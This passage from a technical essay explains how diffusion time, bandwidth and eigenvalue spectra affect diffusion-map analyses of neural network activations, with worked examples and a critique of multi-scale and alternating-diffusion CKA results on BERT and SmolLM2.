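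*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* uses a hybrid of these cases, which Reddy's test did not include. Its weights vary smoothly within each neighbourhood but drop to zero beyond the 64th neighbour. If density is roughly constant nearby, the weight just inside that boundary is about 0.14 for data with two intrinsic dimensions, and it approaches 0.37 as the dimension grows. A token that crosses the boundary can therefore lose substantial weight at once. A larger neighbourhood with the same local scale would make the jump smaller but the matrix denser.

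## Diffusion time as a setting of scale

The bandwidth and the density exponent determine the probabilities of a single step. The diffusion time t is the number of steps the walk takes. After a few steps the walk is usually still near its starting point, so short walks distinguish small groups of points. After many steps it may have moved between groups, and only the largest divisions in the data still affect its position.

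### What changes with t

The matrix Pᵗ, which is P multiplied by itself t times, contains the t-step transition probabilities. For two steps,

P²(i, j) = Σₖ P(i, k) P(k, j)

P²(i, j) is the sum of the probabilities of all routes from i to j through one intermediate point k. More generally, Pᵗ(i, j) is the sum of the probabilities of all routes from i to j that take t steps.

If ψ is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, then

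P²ψ = P(λψ) = λPψ = λ²ψ

and every further step contributes another factor of λ. The eigenvectors of P are therefore eigenvectors of Pᵗ too, with λᵗ in place of λ. An analyst can compute them once and get the map for any t by changing their weights.

The same is true of diffusion distance, which compares where t-step walks from two points end up. Nadler and colleagues prove this by writing the transition probabilities in terms of the eigenvectors:

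Pᵗ(i, u) = π(u) Σₗ λₗᵗ ψₗ(i) ψₗ(u)

Here π(u) is again the share of time a very long walk spends at u. Subtracting the probabilities for j from those for i leaves the differences ψₗ(i) − ψₗ(j). Squaring produces a term for every pair of eigenvectors. When we divide by π(u) and sum over u, the terms that mix two different eigenvectors vanish, because the eigenvectors are at right angles under the weights π(u). The result is

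Dₜ(i, j)² = Σₗ λₗ^(2t) (ψₗ(i) − ψₗ(j))²

Only the factor λₗ^(2t) depends on t. These factors all shrink as t grows, except the one for the constant eigenvector ψ₀, and those with small eigenvalues shrink fastest. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to vary sharply between neighbouring points. Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) therefore describe a larger t as a low-frequency filter in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, and consider more than one step useful for removing noise.

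Any score computed on a single eigenvector is the same at every t, because changing t only multiplies the coordinate by a constant. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order of the points along the coordinate, its correlation with a label, or how well the best cut-off separates two classes. Ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of eigenvectors is unaffected too, because it fits a separate coefficient to each one.

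(The sign can change if an eigenvalue is negative. A Gaussian kernel rules this out, but a kernel that gives weight zero to all but the nearest neighbours does not. A coordinate with a negative eigenvalue flips with each extra step.)

Distances combine several eigenvectors, so they depend on t, as does anything built on distances, such as clusters and lists of nearest neighbours. Suppose the first two eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. Point y differs from x by 1 on ψ₁ only, and point z differs from x by 2.5 on ψ₂ only. After one step, y is 0.9 away from x and z is 1.25 away, so y is nearer. After two steps, the distances are 0.81 and 0.625, so z is nearer.

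### Four points in two pairs

Four points in two pairs, A with B and C with D, show how strongly t can affect distances. Each point has affinity 1 with itself, 0.6 with its partner and 0.2 with each member of the other pair. Every row of the kernel sums to 2, so a walk at A stays there with probability 0.5, moves to B with probability 0.3, and moves to C or D with probability 0.1 each.

The eigenvalues are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the scaling used earlier, the eigenvectors are:

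| Eigenvalue | A | B | C | D | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | one pair against the other |
| 0.2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | A against B |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | C against D |

The distance between partners depends only on the eigenvalue 0.2. The distance between points in different pairs depends on both 0.6 and 0.2:

within a pair: 2√2 × 0.2ᵗ

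between pairs: 2 √(0.36ᵗ + 0.04ᵗ)

The between-pair distance divided by the within-pair distance is therefore √((9ᵗ + 1) / 2).

| t | Walk from A is at A | at B | at C | Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.26 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.0045 | 0.26 | 57 |
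| 8 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.000007 | 0.034 | about 4,600 |

After four steps, a walk from A is almost as likely to be at B as at A, so its position barely depends on which partner it started from. It is still somewhat more likely to be in its starting pair (0.56) than in the other (0.44). All the distances have shrunk, but those within a pair have shrunk far more than those between pairs.

The ratio can be large even when the groups are not well separated. Here the walk leaves its pair on one step in five, and if the affinities come from a Gaussian kernel, the original points are only 1.8 times as far apart between pairs as within them. The ratio reaches 57 because each extra step roughly triples it. Anyone who reports that diffusion distance separates two groups of activations better than another measure should therefore give the value of t and check that the ranking of individual pairs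 of points has also improved.

Lafon and Lee (2006), in *Diffusion Maps and Coarse-Graining*, justify using k-means on diffusion coordinates. K-means searches for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres. Lafon and Lee treat each cluster as a single point of a smaller random walk, whose step probabilities are averages over the cluster's members. They show that the spread of the clusters in diffusion coordinates bounds the error from replacing the original walk with the smaller one.

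In the four-point example, treating each pair as a single state gives a two-state walk that stays in the same state with probability 0.8 at each step. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.6, so it reproduces the original walk's movement between pairs exactly. This works because A and B have the same chance of crossing to the other pair. For real activations, the match is only approximate.

### Very short and very long walks

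At t = 0 the walk has taken no steps, so P⁰ is the identity matrix. The squared distance between any two different points i and j is 1/π(i) + 1/π(j), which depends on how crowded each point's surroundings are, but not on whether i is near j. In the four-point example, all distances between different points are equal.

This holds only if the map keeps every eigenvector. Lafon and Lee say that earlier methods usually picked a number k and gave the first k non-constant eigenvectors equal weight. That amounts to setting t = 0 and dropping the remaining eigenvectors. In the four-point example, A and B have the same position when k = 1, so dropping eigenvectors is enough to group the points.

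As t becomes very large, every row of Pᵗ approaches π, and all distances approach zero. The relative distances usually come to depend on ψ₁ alone, because its weight falls most slowly. The mapped points therefore lie close to a straight line, and k-means mostly just divides that line into segments. If ψ₂ is needed to distinguish a third cluster, k-means will probably miss that cluster.

Coifman and Lafon illustrate the range in between with 900 points in a plane, which form three clusters of about 300. They used one kernel, with ε = 0.7, and plotted three powers of P:

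- At t = 8, the matrix had three blocks, one for each cluster.
- At t = 64, the two closest clusters had merged.
- At t = 1024, all rows were nearly identical.

They define a cluster as a region that a random walk is unlikely to leave. Whether a region qualifies depends on how long the walk runs, which is why they call t a scale parameter. *Diffusion maps for changing data* (2012) likewise describes small powers of P as dividing a data set into several smaller clusters.

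The clusters merge as t grows because the weights of the eigenvectors shrink, although the eigenvectors themselves never change. For illustration, suppose that ψ₁, which separates the distant cluster from the other two, has eigenvalue 0.995, and ψ₂, which separates the two close clusters, has eigenvalue 0.95. At t = 8, their weights are 0.96 and 0.66. At t = 64, they are 0.73 and 0.04, so the contrast between the close clusters is still there but contributes very little to distance. At t = 1024, even the weight of ψ₁ is only 0.006.

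A master's thesis, *Study of the Diffusion Map method* (2025), uses this fact to argue that t is often unnecessary. When it tested the method on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet of points rolled into a spiral, changing t altered the scale of the axes but the plot otherwise looked the same. The thesis warns that plots with fixed axes, such as those in the primer by de la Porte and colleagues, are easy to over-interpret. Clusters seem to merge as t grows, but zooming in shows the original structure. The thesis uses t = 1 throughout.

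The argument is right about plots that stretch each axis to fill the frame and about scores on one eigenvector, but it doesn't extend to distances. The thesis accepts that t changes distances but treats this as irrelevant to a qualitative reading of the data, partly because the relative importance of the coordinates is unclear. A researcher who ranks the nearest neighbours of an activation, or clusters activations in several coordinates, must still give the coordinates some relative weight, so leaving t out means using either t = 1 or equal weights.

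Very large values of t also cause a practical problem. Standard double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits. In the four-point example, the differences between the rows of Pᵗ fall below that precision after about 70 steps, so repeated matrix multiplication loses them. Raising the eigenvalues to the power t avoids this, because a very small number keeps its precision when stored on its own.

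### How t differs from bandwidth

A larger bandwidth ε, like a larger diffusion time t, makes distant points easier to reach. But changing t only raises the existing eigenvalues to a different power, while changing ε alters every weight in the kernel and produces a new walk, so the analyst has to compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues again.

In an ideal case, the number of steps and the bandwidth ε are closely related. Nadler and colleagues interpret ε as both the squared radius of the neighbourhood and the duration of one step. Heat that spreads over a surface for time s, and then for s again, ends up distributed exactly as if it had spread for 2s. So if the walk approximates heat flow well, two steps at bandwidth ε should give nearly the same result as one step at 2ε.

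Shan and Daubechies (2022), in *Diffusion Maps: Using the Semigroup Property for Parameter Tuning*, turn this into a test for choosing the bandwidth. They compute

error(ε) = ‖S(ε)² − S(2ε)‖

where S(ε) is the symmetric relative of P built with bandwidth ε, and the norm is the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a vector. The error lies between 0 and 1, and they consider values above 0.3 large. (They call the kernel width the "diffusion time t", so their advice on choosing t is really advice on choosing ε.)

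On a Swiss roll, with each width tested double the last, the error was smallest at the width that gave the map closest to a rectangle, the true shape of the unrolled sheet. On a helix wound around a ring, the width the test selected gave a good map, while widths 16 times smaller and 4 times larger gave clearly worse ones. The error also became small at very large widths, where the walk treats the whole data set as one blob. An analyst therefore has to look for the minimum among the smaller widths rather than take the lowest value overall.

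The four-point example shows that the match can be imperfect even when the error is small. Doubling the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel replaces each affinity with its square root, so 0.6 becomes 0.77 and 0.2 becomes 0.45.

| Walk | Eigenvalue for the contrast between pairs | Eigenvalue for the contrast within a pair | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at ε | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| Two steps at ε | 0.36 | 0.04 | 6.4 |
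| One step at 2ε | 0.33 | 0.08 | 2.9 |

The error is only 0.04, but the second step separates the pairs much more than doubling the bandwidth does. The test measures absolute differences between eigenvalues. The difference between 0.04 and 0.08 is small by that measure, but it doubles the distance between partners.

Increasing the diffusion time t can't correct for a badly chosen bandwidth ε. On the thesis's Swiss roll, ε = 0.1 unrolled the sheet, while ε = 10,000 gave the same picture as PCA. If the kernel links neighbouring turns of the spiral, each extra step gives the walk another chance to cross the gap. It therefore makes sense to choose ε before varying t.

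### How analysts choose t

The simplest choice is t = 1. Reddy measures class persistence with one-step probabilities. Abel and colleagues also use one-step matrices to compare trained networks. They run the same test inputs through each network, build P from the activations in a hidden layer, and measure the difference between two networks by the entrywise differences between their matrices. A single step is easy to interpret, but the result depends heavily on the bandwidth because one step cannot combine local links into longer routes.

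Coifman and Lafon link t to the number of coordinates. They choose a precision δ and keep eigenvector l only if

λₗᵗ > δ λ₁ᵗ

With δ = 0.1, the four-point example needs all three non-constant eigenvectors at t = 2, because (0.2/0.6)² = 0.11. At t = 3 the value is 0.04, and ψ₁ is enough. The rule also works in reverse. To represent the distances with k coordinates, an analyst needs a t of at least

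ln(1/δ) / ln(λ₁ / λₖ₊₁)

which is about 2.1 in the example, and so rounds up to 3. A large drop after eigenvalue k makes the required t small. When the eigenvalues decline slowly, the required t may be so large that only the broadest structure remains.

The thesis questions this rule because a larger t shrinks the whole map, which would make any absolute error smaller. But the rule divides by λ₁ᵗ, which cancels the overall shrinkage, so it measures the loss of weight relative to ψ₁. The thesis is still right to doubt that a small error means a good map. A longer walk needs fewer coordinates because it loses more detail, so the number of coordinates kept depends on t as well as the data.

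Another approach combines all values of t. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, which describes a tool for biologists, adds up each coordinate over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since

λ + λ² + λ³ + … = λ / (1 − λ)

each eigenvector gets the weight λ / (1 − λ). In the four-point example, the weights are 1.5 for the contrast between pairs and 0.25 for the contrasts within them. The ratio of distances is 4.3, between its values at t = 1 and t = 2. The formula gives great weight to eigenvalues near 1: an eigenvalue of 0.99 gets weight 99, and an eigenvalue of 0.9 gets weight 9. It thus replaces the choice of t with a fixed preference for slow contrasts. TopoMetry calls the result equivalent to placing the coordinates for all times side by side with decaying weights, but this is inaccurate, because adding coordinates and listing them separately lead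 to different distances.

*The basal cell state maintains pancreatic cancers by controlling an immunosuppressive circuit* applies the same weights to 20 diffusion components, on the grounds that common and rare states may be best resolved at different scales. It then ranks the values on each component before further analysis. Multiplying a component by a positive weight doesn't change its ranks, so any other positive weights would have given the same result for that part of the analysis.

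The visualisation method PHATE chooses t based on how the entropy of the eigenvalues falls as t grows. But the right t depends on whether the analyst is interested in small groups or large ones, so no rule can identify it without taking that into account. Once the eigenvectors are known, computing the map at several values of t, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, takes almost no extra time. A finding that holds over a wide range of t is more convincing than one that appears at a single value.

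### CKA written as a random walk

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) tested a version of diffusion time as a way to improve CKA, which scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.

CKA starts with a similarity matrix S for each network, which has one row and one column for each of N inputs. With the usual linear kernel, each entry is the dot product of two activations. Centring subtracts the averages of the rows and columns:

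C = HSH, where H = I − (1/N) 11ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two centred matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. Like any cosine similarity, it stays the same if we multiply either matrix by a positive constant.

Khandait and Gerken observe that a centred matrix can be turned into a table of step probabilities. They let q be a column with 1/N in every position, and define

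P = 1qᵀ + αC

The term 1qᵀ is a walk that jumps to every point with equal probability, and αC raises some of those probabilities and lowers others. Each row of C sums to zero, so each row of P sums to one. The factor α, which is unrelated to the density exponent α, is the largest one guaranteed to keep every entry nonnegative. Centring P removes 1qᵀ and leaves αC. Scaling by α does not change CKA, so the CKA of two such Markov matrices is exactly the ordinary CKA.

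Multi-scale CKA replaces each P with Pᵗ. To see the effect, multiply out two steps:

P² = 1qᵀ1qᵀ + α 1qᵀC + α C1qᵀ + α²C²

The entries of q add up to one, so qᵀ1 = 1 and the first term is just 1qᵀ. Both middle terms are zero, because centring makes the rows and columns of C add up to zero (C1 = 0 and qᵀC = 0). This leaves 1qᵀ + α²C², and repeating the argument gives

Pᵗ = 1qᵀ + αᵗCᵗ

Centring removes 1qᵀ again, and CKA ignores αᵗ. Multi-scale CKA is therefore ordinary CKA applied to Cᵗ.

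With a linear kernel, the eigenvectors of C are the principal components of the activations, given as one score per input, and its eigenvalues are proportional to the variance along each component. Raising C to the power t keeps the components and raises their variances to the power t. If two components have variances of 4 and 1, these become 16 and 1 when t = 2, and the larger component's share of the matrix's squared size rises from 94% to 99.6%.

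So increasing t gives more weight to the leading principal components, but it doesn't make the walk follow a curved surface. Two points on neighbouring turns of a Swiss roll have similar dot products with all the other points, so they remain similar under this walk however many steps it takes.

The three points on a line from the first worked example show how unlike a local walk this is. If A, B and C lie at −1, 0 and 1, the linear kernel gives these probabilities:

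| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

B lies at the mean, so its centred dot product with every point is zero and the walk moves from B to any point with equal probability. Changing t does not affect the CKA score between this set and another set of points on a line, because the data have only one principal component.

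Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that their walks are not local. No step has a probability above 2/N, so a single step is close to a uniform jump. The eigenvalues also differ from those of a local walk. With a linear kernel, the eigenvalues after the first add up to the average squared distance from the mean divided by the largest squared distance, so their sum can't exceed 1. A local walk on data with five well-separated clusters would have five eigenvalues near 1.

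### Multi-scale CKA on a benchmark

Khandait and Gerken tested their scores on ReSi, a public benchmark for measures of similarity between networks. For each architecture and dataset, ReSi has ten networks that differ only in their random training seed, which makes 45 pairs. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that behave more differently. The benchmark checks this with a rank correlation between the similarity scores and the differences in behaviour, where higher values are better. One test compares the networks' accuracy, and another compares the probabilities they assign to the possible answers.

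The main language results come from BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once, and SmolLM2, a small model that generates text. Both classified the sentiment of sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset. The image results below come from two residual networks that classified photographs.

| Test | Plain CKA | Multi-scale CKA | Alternating-diffusion CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
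| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| BERT, outputs | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2, outputs | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-101, accuracy | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Multi-scale CKA scored the same as or lower than plain CKA in all four language tests. It scored 0.02 higher on each of the two residual networks, which gave it the best score of all the measures compared. With only 45 pairs, a rank correlation would have a standard error of roughly 0.15 even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't because each network appears in nine of them. Comparing two measures on the same pairs is less noisy than that, but a gain of 0.02 is still too small to be much evidence of an improvement.

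The fuller results show the same pattern, with a few larger changes. They add the language model ALBERT, the dataset MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and a test based on how often two networks give different answers. Multi-scale CKA did better in two of the 18 language comparisons, equally well in five and worse in eleven. Its largest gain was in the accuracy test for BERT on MNLI, where the score rose from 0.18 to 0.27. Among image models, the score for ResNet-34 rose from −0.07 to 0.09.

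These results are little evidence about diffusion time in general, because the only value above 1 in the experimental set-up is t = 2. The final score is also one third the two-step score and two thirds the plain score, so it is unsurprising that most results barely changed. (Khandait and Gerken write this formula for distance correlation, a relative of CKA, but give it as the rule for their multi-scale variants generally.) The experiment doesn't show how t = 2 performs by itself, or whether t = 8 would be better or worse.

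They also tried a Gaussian kernel, which could in principle capture curved structure. The additional steps again made little difference on SST-2, where no score changed by more than 0.04. On MNLI, scores changed by up to 0.11, in both directions. But these walks are nearly uniform too, because centring and rescaling remove the locality of the kernel. A proper test of diffusion time would build a local walk for each network, without centring it first, and compare the networks over a range of t.

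### Alternating diffusion across layers

Instead of repeating one layer's walk, alternating diffusion takes each step with a different layer's matrix. Roy Lederman and Ronen Talmon developed the method to combine measurements of one phenomenon by different sensors. For two sets of measurements of the same inputs, the combined matrix is

P₂P₁

The combined walk is likely to go from i to j only if some intermediate point is close to i in one set and close to j in the other. The theory assumes that both sets reflect a shared hidden variable and that, given that variable, the remaining variation in one set is independent of that in the other. Under these assumptions, the combined walk behaves like a diffusion on the shared variable alone.

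Khandait and Gerken treat a network's layers as the sets of measurements. With their matrices, the uniform part separates out as before:

P₂P₁ = 1qᵀ + α₂α₁C₂C₁

Taking both factors from the same layer gives multi-scale CKA with t = 2. With different layers, a pattern across the inputs keeps a large weight only if it is prominent in each layer. Two networks can then be compared using one combined matrix per network, which contains information from several depths.

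Khandait and Gerken accept that the independence assumption is unrealistic here because each layer is computed from the one before, so for certain tests they chose layers that were spaced apart. They also argue that the order of multiplication doesn't matter because the eigenvalues stay the same. That is true for two layers, but four or more can have different eigenvalues in different orders, and CKA also depends on the eigenvectors.

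Alternating diffusion did better than plain CKA in three of the four language tests in the table, with the largest gain on BERT's accuracy. But in the fuller set of 18 language comparisons, it did better in only three, and it did worse in all nine on MNLI. For SmolLM2's outputs on MNLI, its correlation was −0.31, compared with 0.08 for plain CKA.

The choice of layers may also have helped. Khandait and Gerken used layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT for the accuracy test but only layers 11 and 12 for the output tests, and they chose different layers again for SmolLM2. They take this to mean that accuracy depends on the whole network, while individual outputs depend on its last layers. But choosing layers separately for each test makes it easier to find a combination that scores well by chance.

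A second benchmark avoids that problem because it used all eight layers of each network. It compares 100 versions of a medium-sized BERT model, from ten pretraining runs with ten fine-tuning runs each, and tests whether similarity scores track accuracy on unusual test questions. On questions about antonyms, one of the two reported rank correlations was 0.41 for alternating diffusion and 0.23 for plain CKA. On questions about numbers, it was 0.20 and 0.12. This is the best evidence that combining layers helps. However, the plain CKA scores are averages over separate layers, so the gain may come from combining layers in any form, not from alternating diffusion in particular.

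Combining many layers, like taking many steps, brings the matrix closer to the uniform walk with each multiplication, until rounding errors hide the remaining differences. Khandait and Gerken therefore used double-precision numbers and combined at most eight layers.

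## What the eigenvalues can and cannot show

The eigenvalues of P determine how quickly each contrast between points fades as the walk gets longer. Researchers also use the full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, to count groups of points, estimate how many steps the walk needs to spread out, look for loops and estimate the dimension of the data. Each use depends on conditions that neural network activations may not meet.

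### Counting groups

If the points form k pieces with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues equal 1, as von Luxburg showed in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). If f is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, then

Σᵢⱼ K(i, j) (f(i) − f(j))² = 0

No term in the sum is negative, so every term is zero. Therefore f must have the same value at any two linked points, and so throughout each piece. Each piece contributes one independent vector of this kind.

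A Gaussian kernel never gives a weight of exactly zero, so only one eigenvalue equals 1 and the question is how many others come close. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, prove that k eigenvalues are close to 1 if and only if one can divide the points into k groups that the walk rarely leaves. For two groups there is a simple formula, Cheeger's inequality. Consider every group that holds at most half of the walk's long-run visits, and let φ be the lowest chance of leaving such a group in one step. Then

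(1 − λ₁) / 2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2(1 − λ₁))

In the example with four points in two pairs, λ₁ is 0.6 and the walk leaves its pair on 20% of steps, which is exactly the lower limit. If λ₁ were 0.99, φ could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

These groups need not be clusters in the ordinary sense. Suppose 100 points lie evenly around a ring, and the walk stays put half the time and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbours. Eleven eigenvalues are above 0.97. One can cut the ring into arcs that the walk rarely leaves, but the cuts could go anywhere.

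Analysts therefore look for a large drop, or spectral gap, after the eigenvalues near 1. Von Luxburg tested this on points drawn from four bell curves along a line. When the curves were well separated, the first four eigenvalues were close to 1 and a clear gap followed. The gap shrank as the curves widened, and it vanished once they overlapped so much that a person could not have counted them from the histogram either.

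The largest gap can also be ambiguous. The four-point example has eigenvalues 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the drop after the first equals the drop after the second, and the rule doesn't determine whether there is one group or two. The number of groups it gives also changes with diffusion time, because raising the eigenvalues to a higher power tends to move the largest gap towards the start of the list, which gives fewer groups.

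*An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) reports that the rule mainly works for well-separated data and fails when groups exist at several scales. CIFAR-100 may well have this problem, because its 100 classes belong to 20 superclasses and either number is a correct count of the groups.

### Equally separated classes

Reddy's idealised model of Gaussian classes also gives the eigenvalues exactly when all K classes are equally far apart. The average weight between two classes, relative to the average weight within one, is then the same for every pair and can be written e^(−c). The walk between classes then has the matrix

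P = [(1 − e^(−c)) I + e^(−c) 11ᵀ] / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−c))

Every entry of 11ᵀ is one, so multiplying it by a vector whose entries add up to zero gives zero, and only the first term acts on such a vector. There are K − 1 independent vectors of this kind, and they all have the eigenvalue

λ = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−c))

| Separation c | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
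| 3 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The same separation between classes can therefore give an eigenvalue near 1 or near 0, depending on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the walk can move from one class to any of 99 others, and these small probabilities add up. An analyst therefore cannot use a fixed cut-off such as 0.9 to decide whether classes are separate.

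The average eigenvalue is easy to calculate even though real classes are not equally far apart, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. In Reddy's CIFAR-10 networks, the average chance of staying in the same class was 0.718 after the last stage. The ten eigenvalues therefore add up to 7.18, and since one of them is 1, the other nine average 0.69. The links between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, spread the eigenvalues around this average.

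### Relaxation time

The relaxation time is

1 / (1 − λ*)

where λ* is the largest eigenvalue after the first, ignoring signs. According to *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), it gives bounds on the mixing time, the number of steps after which a walk from any starting point is close to its long-run distribution. The bounds apply to reversible walks, which include every walk built from a symmetric kernel. If "close" means that no set of points has a probability more than δ away from its long-run value, the standard bounds are

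(1/(1 − λ*) − 1) ln(1/(2δ)) ≤ mixing time ≤ ln(1/(δ π_min)) / (1 − λ*)

where π_min is the long-run probability of the least visited point. In the four-point example, the relaxation time is 2.5 steps. For δ = 0.01 the bounds are 5.9 and 15 steps, and the true mixing time is 8. For 3,000 equally visited points, the mixing time would be between about 4 and 13 relaxation times if the walk is slow.

An analyst of activations has built P and can calculate the relaxation time from its eigenvalues, but the result depends on how P was built. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, study the harder problem of estimating the relaxation time from one observed walk, without knowing P.

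The length of a diffusion step depends on the choice of bandwidth ε. On a smooth shape, 1 − λ is roughly proportional to ε, so halving ε roughly doubles the relaxation time in steps. The relaxation time is more sensitive to ε when the data have separate classes. In Reddy's model with K = 10, reducing c from 5 to 3 cuts the relaxation time from 15.7 steps to 2.9. If the variance within each class initially equals ε, multiplying ε by 2.3 is enough to cause this drop, even though the activations stay the same.

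Comparing relaxation times across layers therefore requires a common rule for the bandwidth. Alternatively, dividing 1 − λ by ε gives a rate that does not depend on ε in the smooth case. The steps are moves between data points, not layers of the network or tokens in a text, so a long relaxation time doesn't mean that a model takes long to change topic.

### Pairs of eigenvalues and loops

On an evenly spaced loop, shifting a pattern along the loop doesn't change its eigenvalue, so eigenvalues come in pairs. For example, on a ring of 12 months, a wave that peaks in January has the same eigenvalue as one that peaks in April. Three arrangements of 12 points, a ring, a line and a set of clusters, show how far these pairs help to identify a loop. On the ring and the line, the walk stays put half the time and moves to each neighbour a quarter of the time, except at the ends of the line, where it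 stays put three quarters of the time. The clusters are three tight groups of four points, with c = 3.

| Arrangement | First five eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Ring | 1, 0.93, 0.93, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Line | 1, 0.98, 0.93, 0.85, 0.75 |
| Three equal clusters | 1, 0.86, 0.86, 0, 0 |

The clusters also produce two exactly equal eigenvalues, though they contain no loop, because Reddy's formula gives K − 1 equal eigenvalues and here K = 3. A flat square sheet is another counterexample, because its two sides have equal length and so give equal eigenvalues.

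Activations that form a loop may still show no pairs of equal eigenvalues if one stretch of the loop is thinly sampled, so the absence of pairs does not rule out a loop. In the ring example, weakening one link would split the pairs, and cutting it turns the ring into the line and destroys every pair. A plot of ψ₁ against ψ₂ is a better test, because a ring gives a circle with an empty centre and the points in order around it, while three clusters give three clumps.

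### Dimension from the rate of decay

Weyl's law links the eigenvalues of the Laplacian on a smooth shape to its dimension m. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive it and use it to read dimension from the growth of the eigenvalues. The number of Laplacian eigenvalues below x grows like x^(m/2), so eigenvalue k grows like k^(2/m). When P approximates heat flow on the shape,

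1 − λₖ ≈ constant × ε × k^(2/m)

as long as the result is small. An analyst can plot the logarithm of 1 − λₖ against the logarithm of k, measure the slope and divide 2 by it to estimate m.

The method loses precision quickly as the dimension rises. Under the formula, 1 − λₖ grows 10,000-fold between k = 1 and k = 100 when m = 1, and 100-fold when m = 2. It grows only 2.5-fold when m = 10 and 2.2-fold when m = 12, so a little noise is enough to make 10 dimensions look like 12.

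Weyl's law describes the eigenvalues at large k, which a finite sample represents worst because their eigenvectors vary over distances too short for the points to resolve. In the 12-point ring, the values of 1 − λ for the first four pairs are in the ratio 1 : 3.7 : 7.5 : 11.2, whereas a true circle gives 1 : 4 : 9 : 16. *Spectral Graph Complexity* (2022) estimates the dimension of networks from how fast these values grow, by analogy with Weyl's law, and acknowledges that its authors know of no version of the law for finite graphs.

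Another way to estimate dimension is to look for a gap in the spectrum after m eigenvalues, because the slowest patterns on a shape with m equal sides are its m coordinates. *Estimating Network Dimension When the Spectrum Struggles* (Grindrod, Higham and de Kergorlay, 2023) tested this on 3,000 random points with 25 coordinates each. When the weights were one over the distance, the spectrum had no visible gap at 25. When the graph linked each point to its 240 nearest neighbours, a jump appeared at 25, but noise in the links degraded it. The data had the same dimension both times, so the difference came from how the graph was built.

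They recommend checking the spectrum against twoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2^(1/m), which is 1.41 for m = 2 and 1.03 for m = 25. On the points with inverse-distance weights, twoNN gave estimates of 18.6 and 18.4 dimensions in two trials, and about 16.6 with only 300 points. These are underestimates because, as Grindrod and colleagues explain, a 25-dimensional cube has over 33 million corners, and 3,000 points cannot come near most of them.

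### Noise and self-weights

High-dimensional noise can produce almost any eigenvalue. The cloud of 3,000 random unit vectors in 8,192 dimensions has no groups, loops or curves, and its spectrum depends almost entirely on the bandwidth.

| ε | Steps on which the walk moves | Every eigenvalue after the first | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 in 3,000 | about 0.9997 | about 3,000 steps |
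| 0.25 | half | about 0.50 | about 2 steps |
| 0.5 | 98% | about 0.02 | about 1 step |

At the narrowest bandwidth, all 3,000 eigenvalues are near 1 because each point is a group of its own. The cause is the weight of 1 that every point has with itself. If a walk stays put with an extra probability a, each eigenvalue λ becomes a + (1 − a)λ, which is closer to 1. Setting the self-weights to zero brings all the eigenvalues after the first to within about 0.01 of zero at each of the three bandwidths. (The eigenvalues must then add up to zero, so some are negative.)

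Ding and Wu (2020), in *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and bandwidth on graph Laplacian spectrum*, work out what happens when the data contain both noise and a signal. In their main model, the signal varies along one direction, the noise has variance 1 in each of p directions, and the number of points n is comparable to p. Token activations are often in this range, as with the 3,000 points and 8,192 dimensions above. Their results depend on how the variance of the signal compares with n, when the bandwidth is p:

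- **Weak signal.** If the variance grows more slowly than n, nearly all eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution that random matrix theory predicts for noise. Up to three eigenvalues can lie outside this bulk even when the signal is too weak to add one. The largest belongs to the nearly constant eigenvector, and the others come from the shape of the kernel.
- **Intermediate signal.** If the variance still grows more slowly than n but faster than √n, a single signal direction can produce several outlying eigenvalues. Ding and Wu cannot say exactly how many. PCA would give at most one.
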